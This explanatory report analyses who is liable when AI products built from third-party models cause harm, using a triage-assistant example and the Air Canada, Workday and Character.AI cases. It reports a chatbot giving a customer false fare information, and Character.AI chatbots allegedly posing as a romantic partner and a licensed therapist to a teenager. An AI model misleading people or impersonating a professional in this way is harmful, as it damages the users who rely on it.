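# Who answers for harm in AI supply chains built from third-party models and APIs

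## The parties in an AI supply chain and how each can be held to account

An AI supply chain is the group of organisations that supply the data, models, software, hosting and services behind an AI product. Most AI products have one, because few companies can afford to train a leading model. The others rent a finished model over the internet, or download one, and build on it. Each company controls one part of the product and relies on other companies for the rest. If the product harms somebody, it can be unclear which company should have prevented the harm, which should have checked the faulty part, and which has to pay.

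A company is upstream of another when it is closer to the making of a component, and downstream when it is closer to the person who uses the product or feels its effects. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the supply chain as more a network than a line, since the same firm can supply one company and buy from another, and user data often flows back to the developer that trained the model.

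### The parties

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants into six roles: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing companies and users. Assessing liability requires finer distinctions, because a company that publishes a model's trained parameters (its "weights") for anyone to download is in a very different position from one that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an API, an interface that lets one program call another.

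| Party | What it controls | What it can usually see | Whom it has a contract with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which data it collects, and how it cleans and labels them | Its own data, rarely what a model learned from them | The developer or fine-tuner that buys the data; nobody, if a developer copied them from the web |
| Model developer | Design, training and testing of the base model | Training records and test results, little about later uses | Data suppliers, cloud hosts, distributors |
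| Open-weight publisher | What it releases, under which licence, with which documents | Download counts and public offshoots | Anyone who accepts the licence, usually without payment |
| API provider | The running model, its updates and filters, and who gets access | Traffic through the API, little of the product around it | The integrator, mostly on standard terms |
| Cloud host | Servers, storage, uptime, physical security | Its customer's account and usage | Whoever rents the servers |
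| Fine-tuner | The extra training and the change in behaviour that results | Its own data and tests | The company that hires it, and the base model's licensor |
| Integrator | The product: choice of model, instructions, screens, warnings | The product's inputs and outputs | Suppliers upstream, deployers downstream |
| Deployer | Whether to use the product, on whom, and with what supervision | The setting and the people affected | The integrator, often the people it serves |
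| User | What to type in and whether to follow the answer | The screen | An employer or the product's seller |
| Injured person | Usually nothing | The harm, and perhaps not even that AI played a part | At most the deployer |

One company can appear in several rows. OpenAI trains models, sells API access to them and runs its own chatbot, while Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models as well as their own.

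### A triage assistant, built two ways

A small software company might sell clinics an emergency triage assistant that suggests how urgent a case is after a nurse types in the patient's symptoms. The software company is the integrator, the clinic is the deployer, the nurse is the user, and the patient suffers if the assistant rates a heart attack as no more urgent than indigestion.

In version A the integrator rents a general-purpose model through an API. The product sends each description of symptoms to the API provider's servers, which return a suggestion. The integrator writes the instructions that precede the nurse's text, but it never has a copy of the model, and the provider can update, restrict or withdraw it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that such providers typically offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts and disclaim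 responsibility for what results from using the service. They also make few if any checks on who their customers are or what they intend, so the provider may well not know that a triage product exists.

In version B the integrator downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on emergency records bought from two hospitals, and runs it on rented cloud servers. This makes the integrator the fine-tuner as well. It can freeze the version it tested, and nobody else can switch the model off. But it no longer has support from a supplier. The publisher received no payment, doesn't know about the clinics, and cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded.

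### Four kinds of answerability

Suppose a patient with an unusual heart attack waits four hours because the assistant suggested "not urgent". A company in the chain can be answerable in four ways, and it may be answerable in one way without being answerable in the others.

**Regulatory duties** apply whether or not anyone is harmed. A regulator can demand tests, records and human supervision, and can punish a company for lacking them. The EU's AI Act treats emergency triage as a high-risk use and places most of the duties on the system's "provider", which here would normally be the integrator. Health products tend to have several regulators, each concerned with a different link in the supply chain. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, gives the example of a British tool that checks lung X-rays for cancer and contains another firm's voice-recognition model. The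 medicines regulator assesses the tool's safety, the data protection and equality regulators can ask for the documents on the models inside it, and the Care Quality Commission looks at the hospital's care. Brown also warns that the small firm selling to the customer may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk in its product.

**Compensation** after harm has two main routes, negligence and strict liability. In negligence, the patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it took less than reasonable care, that this caused the injury, and that an injury of this kind was foreseeable. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), that means proving what the defendant should have done differently. This is manageable against the clinic, because the nurse should have looked at the patient. Against a model developer, the patient would have to name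 the test that a careful developer would have run, without having seen any of the developer's records. Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. This is easier, but the patient still has to find the defect. Where several companies are liable for the same injury, the law may let the patient collect the whole sum from any one of them and leave that company to recover the others' shares.

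In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. Its main conclusion is that existing law can deal with them. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the statement is non-binding guidance. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a careless user or the developer of a narrow application is a likely defendant, while the developer of a foundation model (a large model that others build on) will mostly escape liability for uses it could not foresee. That suggests the clinic and the integrator are the likelier defendants here. But a foundation model developer that advertises its model as good for nearly everything will struggle to argue that medical questions were unforeseeable.

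Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that a healthcare body may stay liable for a third party's AI tool because it cannot transfer its duty to the patient to a supplier. It may then seek a contribution from the developer at fault. A clinic can therefore owe a patient full compensation for harm caused by a model that it did not choose, could not inspect and did not know about.

**Contract** terms will settle most questions about which company bears a loss, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), with negligence as the main route where no contract exists. The patient has no contract with the upstream companies, so a claim against them would mainly rest on negligence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that contract can divide a loss between provider and deployer but does nothing for the person harmed.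 If the API provider in version A has capped its liability at a year's fees, the patient can still sue the integrator for the full amount. The cap then limits what the integrator can recover from the provider, and the integrator may go bankrupt as a result. In version B there is only a licence, and open licences usually disclaim as much liability as the law allows.

**Assurance** is evidence that a component is what its supplier says it is: test results, signatures, audits, certificates, or a model card, which is a short document on what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Assurance does not compensate people who are harmed, but the other three kinds of accountability depend on it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that companies that build on general-purpose models depend on upstream assurances about the model's behaviour and on access to information about its limits.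 Without them, an integrator cannot do the work that regulation requires of it, and a court has little evidence for deciding whether the integrator was careful.

The integrator in the triage example carries all four kinds. The open-weight publisher in version B may owe the integrator nothing beyond the licence, even if it wrote an excellent model card. The cloud host owes its customer working servers but will seldom owe the patient anything, because Cobbe and colleagues would count it among the suppliers whose support does not meaningfully affect the outcome.

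### Why chains make this hard

Philosophers and lawyers have long discussed the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to pin responsibility on any one of them. In an AI supply chain, the contributors are different companies. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* gives the standard case, in which company A supplies data, B trains the base model, C fine-tunes it and D deploys it, and nobody can easily prove each one's share in the harm. In version B of the triage assistant, the following could all be true: the hospitals' records contained too few unusual heart attacks, the base model already had the same gap, fine-tuning made the assistant less likely to answer "urgent", and the nurse would have overruled it had the night been quieter.

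Some scholars take this as an argument for strict liability, according to the online legal journal Jotwell's review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper. Under strict liability the patient need not show who was careless, but the law must still decide which party is liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on the economics of accident law, in which liability belongs with the party that can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. Where several parties could each reduce it, exempting one gives that party a reason to spend too little on safety. Making the integrator alone pay would be simple for the patient, but it would give the model developer little reason to fix a fault that only the developer can fix, unless the integrator can recover the money from the developer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, make a similar objection to placing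 all regulatory duties on one party, which would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control.

Parts of an AI system also behave differently once combined. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, with AI components, which mix "much like a blended soup". An investigator who has only the fine-tuned model in version B cannot readily tell which behaviour came from the base model and which from the hospital records. This is a problem for proposals such as that of *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which would assign liability for a failure in one layer of a system to whoever controls that layer. The idea is attractive for servers or access controls, but it works much less well where training has merged two layers.

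Version A has its own difficulties. If the API provider updates its model, the same symptoms may produce a different ranking the next day, and the integrator may have no instruction that restores the old behaviour. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a user's text), notes that each organisation in a chain can add its own while seeing only what it added. The provider's instruction to be cautious about medical advice and the integrator's instruction to be brief could each be sensible, but together produce a short, vague answer when the nurse needed a direct one. Asking the system to explain itself is of limited help. Using an AI hiring tool as their example, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues showed that explanations lose accuracy as a chain gets longer and wider, because the last company has to build its explanation on those from its suppliers.

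Much of this stems from what Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon, "the point beyond which an actor cannot 'see'". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn. Beyond that, it may not know who is involved. The limit applies both up and down the chain. The API provider knows how it trained the model but does not know about the clinics, and the integrator, which does, has no access to the training. Managing the risk properly requires knowledge of both the training and the use, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party knows enough about both.

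The clinic is at the end of the supply chain. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a regulated organisation may be unaware of a risk in its own AI system: a supplier may know of the risk but keep quiet for commercial reasons, a supplier may not have noticed it, or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' parts and first appear when the clinic starts using the product. Better paperwork would help when a supplier keeps quiet, but it would do little about a risk that nobody has yet observed.

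Companies can see somewhat further along the supply chain if they take extra steps. Cobbe and colleagues discuss checking new customers as banks do, monitoring how customers use a service, and tracking data as it passes between firms. They are not optimistic about these measures, because monitoring, for instance, reaches only a step or two along the chain.

### How concentrated the chain is

Until recently, the evidence on who depends on whom consisted mostly of case studies and maps of single platforms. Cen and colleagues tried to measure these dependencies. For each of 36 large model providers, they ran Google searches for terms such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing" for every month from November 2022 to October 2026. The searches returned over 13,000 documents, largely news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model then extracted every relationship between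 two parties from these documents. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand. Forty-five were right in all five details they compared, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. After cleaning, the network held 4,520 organisations and 37,472 relationships, counting each relationship once for every month in which it appeared.

The concentration measures include only established ties between companies. The Gini coefficient in the table is 0 when every company has the same number of ties and 1 when one company has them all. The last column gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure in competition law.

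| Part of the network | Companies | Gini | Ties held by the top 10% | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties. Through supply relationships alone, OpenAI has 852 organisations within two steps downstream and Google has 1,019. In one entry, ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business. The accountability horizon extends only about two steps, so a fault in a leading model can spread to hundreds of organisations that its developer can barely see. Concentration also helps explain the take-it-or-leave-it contracts, because the triage company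 needs its model supplier far more than the supplier needs it.

The search began with 36 model providers, so those companies were bound to look central in the figures, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge. A tie is any publicly reported relationship, whatever its size, so a pilot project can count as much as a billion-dollar supply deal. The researchers think that weighting ties by revenue would show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration is rising. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share did drift upwards after a dip in 2023, but they report that the equal-sized equivalent did too, which on its own would suggest that ties are spreading across more companies. About 80% of the ties appear in only one document, and a contract between a small triage vendor and a clinic probably wouldn't appear in any.

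## Air Canada and Workday: the company that uses a tool and the vendor that supplies it

People harmed by an AI product usually know only the company that used it on them. A customer misled by Air Canada's chatbot brought a claim against the airline and won. A job applicant who blamed hiring software for his rejections sued the software's vendor, Workday, instead of the employers, and that case is still undecided.

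### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page which said that the airline gave no such discount after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the discount within a week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

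Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", the phrase that made the case famous, and was responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. California has since barred the related defence that an AI acted autonomously.

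Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and lose money as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada could not explain why the linked page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. It also relied on the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88 in damages. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

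The tribunal found Air Canada liable, but its decision has very little authority. The tribunal decides small claims, and no court has to follow it. Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Business Law Today points out that the ruling is not a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, the law academic Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools.

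The tribunal did not mention a software vendor in its decision. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so we can't tell from the decision who built it or how it worked. Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it may well have followed a script.

The reasoning also leaves room for companies that buy their chatbots from someone else to avoid liability. Moffatt's claim required carelessness, even though being responsible for everything on one's website sounds like strict liability. An airline that had chosen a reputable vendor and tested the chatbot thoroughly could argue that it had taken reasonable care, even if the chatbot's answer was wrong. Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken such steps.

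### Why Workday said the law did not apply to it

Workday sells personnel software to employers by subscription. Its platform collects job applications on the employer's own website and includes AI features that help to screen them. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out the allegations of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform from 2017 onwards and every employer turned him down. One rejection allegedly came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was for a job that allegedly matched the one he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. Mobley also alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and that personality tests on the platform screen out people with depression.

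Federal laws against workplace discrimination apply to "employers" and "employment agencies". Workday argued that it was neither, because it only supplied software. The court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), Mobley had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture.

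He tried again with three theories, arguing that Workday was an employment agency, the employers' agent, and an "indirect employer", meaning a company that interferes with someone's chances of working for another. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported him on all three, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024).

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that these words make employers liable for their agents without making the agents liable. Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late and that it contradicted the statutes' plain wording. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had already held that a third party can be liable if an employer hands it a function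 that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring.

She tested Workday's position with an example. Suppose a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the bias to be liable for intentional discrimination. So without agent liability, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in her example.

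Lin also refused to treat software differently from people. In an earlier case, a court had held a pension administrator liable for using tables that gave men higher payments than women. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculation. Lin focused on the function that the employer had handed over, and Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools rejected some candidates and recommended others.

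But she said that a spreadsheet's maker is not an employer's agent when the employer uses the spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over forty. An email provider that carries the rejection letters is not the employer's agent either, because neither program takes part in deciding whom to hire.

The employment agency theory failed because an agency finds workers for employers, whereas Mobley had found the jobs himself and encountered Workday's software only when he applied. Lin did not rule on the indirect employer theory. She found that Mobley had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. The surviving claim alleged "disparate impact", which means that a practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whatever anyone intended.

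### What the court has and has not decided

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join his age claim (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Applicants qualify if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically. The group excludes people whom an employer screened using only its own criteria, for the same reason as in the spreadsheet example.

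The test at this stage is lenient, and passing it only means that people receive a notice about the case. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin replied that if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025), HR Dive and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported the smaller rulings that followed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarize the June 2026 order in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. None of the rulings in the table is a finding that Workday discriminated against anyone.

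| Date | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | The complaint says too little about Workday's role | Dismissed, with permission to amend |
| July 2024 | Workday can be the employers' agent, but is not an employment agency | Disparate impact claims proceed |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over can join the age claim | Preliminary, and Workday can ask the court to reverse it |
| July 2025 | Users of HiredScore, a screening tool that Workday acquired in 2024, can join too (Bloomberg Law) | The group stays as wide as before, for now |
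| March 2026 | The federal age law protects job applicants (HR Dive) | The age claim proceeds, but some California claims and one person's disability claim need amending |
| June 2026 | California's discrimination law can cover what Workday does from its headquarters there (Maatman and colleagues) | The amended California claims proceed |
| July 2026 | Workday cannot appeal immediately on the age law (Law360) | The case continues before Lin |

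On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the applicants' request for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants could still rely on the same legal theory, but they would have to sue individually, which few could afford.

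Workday's arguments show how hard it is to prove harm from a tool that thousands of companies use in different ways. Workday says that two companies built the three features in dispute, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that the AI scored most of the people who joined the case. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

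Workday also says that the applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from both the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison cannot show whether the software raised the rejection rate among older applicants in general, because people join a case like this when employers keep rejecting them. But it does make it harder for any one applicant to blame the software for a particular rejection.

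Workday holds some of the missing evidence. The company told the court in 2025 that its contracts prevented it from looking at applicants' data, but Lin noted that the contracts make an exception for court orders and that Workday can see which customers have enabled AI features. In June 2026, Law360 reported, a judge ruled that lawyer-client confidentiality protects Workday's own bias tests, so the applicants won't see them. Those tests may be the best evidence of whether the tools treat groups differently.

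### How far up the chain the agent theory goes

Workday sold and advertised its tools for use in hiring. A smaller vendor might instead rent a general-purpose model through an API, send it each CV with a job description, and show the employer the score that comes back. The *Mobley* rulings do not settle whether the API provider would then also be the employer's agent.

Lin's focus on function gives an applicant a decent argument that it would. If the vendor's program only passes documents back and forth, the model does the evaluating. Unlike the spreadsheet, the model scores applicants by criteria the employer never chose. Lin's example of the hidden bias also applies here. If a developer knew that its model marked down graduates of historically Black colleges and told nobody, the vendor and the employer would lack any intent to discriminate, so an applicant could sue only the developer for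 intentional discrimination. This matters less for disparate impact, where the vendor and the employer could be liable whatever they knew.

The June 2026 ruling helps the applicant a little more. Workday had argued that its liability under California law depended on its customers' liability. Maatman and colleagues report that Lin relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision to hold that an agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities on the employer's behalf. An applicant would therefore not have to prove a case against each employer first.

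But the API provider could reply that no employer delegated any work to it. The employer hired the vendor and may not know which model the vendor uses. The provider agreed to process text for a fee, often without knowing that the text consists of job applications. Lin wrote that many software vendors are not agents because employers have not given them responsibility for traditional employment functions, and that describes a general model provider well. An applicant could argue that the provider is a subagent because the vendor passed part of the work on to it. But a subagent normally has to agree to act for the employer, and a standard API contract is unlikely to include that agreement.

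The lack of delegation is probably a decisive defence for a provider that sells only access to a model. It is a much weaker defence for a provider that sells a CV-ranking feature or fine-tunes its model on a vendor's hiring records, because that provider knows what the model is used for and has shaped how it performs the task. The publisher of an open-weight model is better protected than either, because it takes no part in running the product.

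The dispute over the Workday Assessment Connector comes close to raising the issue in *Mobley* itself. The applicants say the Connector can learn which candidates an employer dislikes and recommend fewer people like them. Workday's lawyers told the US District Court for the Northern District of California, without offering evidence, that it is only a bridge to other companies' AI. If that is right, employers who use it may have delegated the screening to those other companies, and for that feature Workday would look more like the email provider.

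The theory also depends on the words "any agent" in employment statutes. A patient whom a triage assistant wrongly ranked as "not urgent" could not rely on those words. The patient would have to sue the model's developer for negligence or under product liability law, which was at issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

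## Garcia v. Character Technologies: suing the supplier of the underlying technology

Megan Garcia's lawsuit went further up the supply chain than *Moffatt* or *Mobley*. She sued Character Technologies, which made a chatbot app, its two founders, and Google, which had employed the founders and later rented computing power to the company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that Google had made a component of the app. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

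Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. His mental health declined over the following months, and he died by suicide in February 2024. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told the US Senate that chatbots on the app had posed as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist, and that the app had no way to alert an adult when her son mentioned suicidal thoughts.

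### What Garcia alleged and what Google denied

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises Garcia's allegations. As engineers at Google, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees worried that people would read too much meaning into the text such models produce. But Google encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. Garcia alleged that they began work on their own company while still at Google, that the model behind Character.AI was first built there, and that they left in November 2021 to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand.

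Character.AI opened to the public about a year later. In May 2023 the company became a Google Cloud customer. Google supplied the specialised chips that powered the model and received a convertible note, a loan the lender can exchange for shares. In August 2024 the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's model. Google also rehired the founders and hired several other key employees.

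The licence is weak evidence that Google supplied anything, because Google received technology from Character.AI under it. It also came five months after Sewell's death, so it cannot have contributed to the death. At most, it shows how close the two companies were.

Google told the court that it was only an investor and a service provider, and that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google part in the app. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson said that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role* reports that Google also said it had no ownership stake in Character Technologies.

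Garcia sued Google over the research behind Character.AI's language model and the computers the model ran on. Google was not an API provider in this case, because the model was Character Technologies' own.

### When the maker of a part is liable

American judges take much of their product liability law from the Restatements, which are summaries of legal rules by the American Law Institute. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that these are not official law, although courts often treat them almost like statutes. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* deals with components. A company that sells a sound part is not liable merely because somebody else built a dangerous product with it. It is liable in two situations:

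- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm. A tyre that bursts at normal speed is an example.
- The component's maker substantially participates in integrating it into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. The component may work perfectly well on its own.

Substantial participation means more than working with a customer. The Florida judge cited an earlier case about a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That court held that this collaboration was not enough, because most components are designed to work inside a finished product.

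### What the judge decided

Judge Anne Conway was ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue.

On the component theory, Conway first ruled out liability for published research. If Garcia meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a component. Conway compared this with a case in which generic drug makers had copied the label of a brand-name drug. The brand-name companies had not supplied a part simply by writing a label that others chose to use. But Garcia's allegations were sufficient because she had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to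 the design of Character.AI.

Conway based her finding of substantial participation on Google's cloud services. Garcia had alleged that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words.

The ruling's reasoning is weakest on cloud services. Renting out the computers that run a model is different from helping to build the model into an app. Almost every AI product needs rented chips, and if supplying something indispensable counted as participation, the seat maker should have lost too, because every car needs seats. Read broadly, the ruling would expose cloud hosts to many claims they now have little reason to fear. Other judges may prefer a narrower reading, in which the cloud services mattered because Google had allegedly also contributed technology to the model.

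Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of another company's wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Conway pointed to the alleged internal research into LaMDA's dangers as evidence of knowledge. For substantial help, she cited allegations that Google had tailored its cloud services to Character.AI's needs and sold them only to highly sophisticated customers. She contrasted this with a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided terrorists by running platforms that anyone could use.

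The finding on knowledge might not have held up under closer examination of the evidence. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that Conway could not yet consider what Google or Character.AI had done to fix the problems after 2021. Knowing that a prototype was risky also falls short of knowing that another company's app was defective two years later. Another problem with the theory is that Google's own safety research became the evidence against the company, so a supplier that had never studied the risks would have been safer from this claim. The component-parts doctrine is better in this respect because a supplier can be strictly liable for a defective part without having known about the defect.

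Two of Conway's other rulings matter to every company in the chain. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have put it outside strict product liability. Conway held that it was a product as far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia could therefore complain that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked ways to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, see the same approach in lawsuits over social media addiction. Judges there ask whether a particular feature resembles something product liability law already covers, and avoid deciding whether software as a whole is a product.

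The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why text from a language model expresses anything. They could have made the argument again later with better support.

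On the negligence claims, Conway found that the defendants owed a duty of care because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She did not discuss Google separately, even though Character.AI had released the app. In a negligence case against an upstream supplier, one of the main disputes would probably be how much the supplier could control.

### The settlement and the lawsuits since

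In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and cases brought by families in other states. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The May 2025 order is therefore one trial judge's view of untested allegations. Lawyers can cite the order, but other courts do not have to follow it.

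Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, which shows why families might want a second defendant. The company says in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and is trying to sell its assets. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Anyone who wins damages from Character.AI for past harm will probably have to compete with its other creditors, whereas Google could pay in full.

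As of December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on whether a company that supplies a model for another company's product is liable as a component maker. The closest pending case may be a suit against OpenAI and Microsoft by the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son. They allege that ChatGPT intensified the son's delusions about his mother (Fortune, 2025). They also accuse Microsoft, an OpenAI shareholder, of approving an unsafe version of the chatbot (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft Sued Over Mother's Murder By Son*). That claim is about an investor's influence over a release, so even a ruling against Microsoft might do little to clarify whether component suppliers are liable.

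Other recent lawsuits concern companies' own chatbots. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false statements by Bard, its former chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). In a California case over a man's suicide, Google argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). If judges accept this argument for a company's own chatbot, suing the supplier of a model inside another company's product will be even harder.

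### Rented and downloaded models

In version A, where the integrator rents the model through an API, the patient whose heart attack the triage assistant rated "not urgent" could argue that the model is a defective component. The patient would first have to persuade the court that access to a model on someone else's servers counts as a product. Conway's ruling helps only a little, because it concerned an app that people install on their phones. (EU law now expressly treats software as a product and covers defective components.) The patient would also need evidence of how the model behaved that day, and the API provider may have since replaced that version of the model.

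The patient could instead try to show that the API provider substantially participated in the integration. This would almost certainly fail if the integrator only signed up online and accepted the standard terms, because the provider did not help design the product. The patient could cite Conway's reasoning about Google's chips, since the provider runs the model every time a nurse types in symptoms and the product could not work without it, but the car seat case weighs against this argument. The claim becomes much stronger if the provider's engineers helped the integrator choose the model, write its instructions or decide when it should answer "urgent". API providers increasingly offer this sort of help to large customers, and it could make them liable when sound components are combined badly.

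The evidence is easier to obtain in version B, where the integrator downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it. Anyone can download the same base model and give it the same symptoms. If it makes the same mistake, the fault probably predates the fine-tuning. If it answers correctly, the integrator's training or instructions are the more likely cause. This test will not always be conclusive, because fine-tuning can bring out a weakness that the base model rarely shows.

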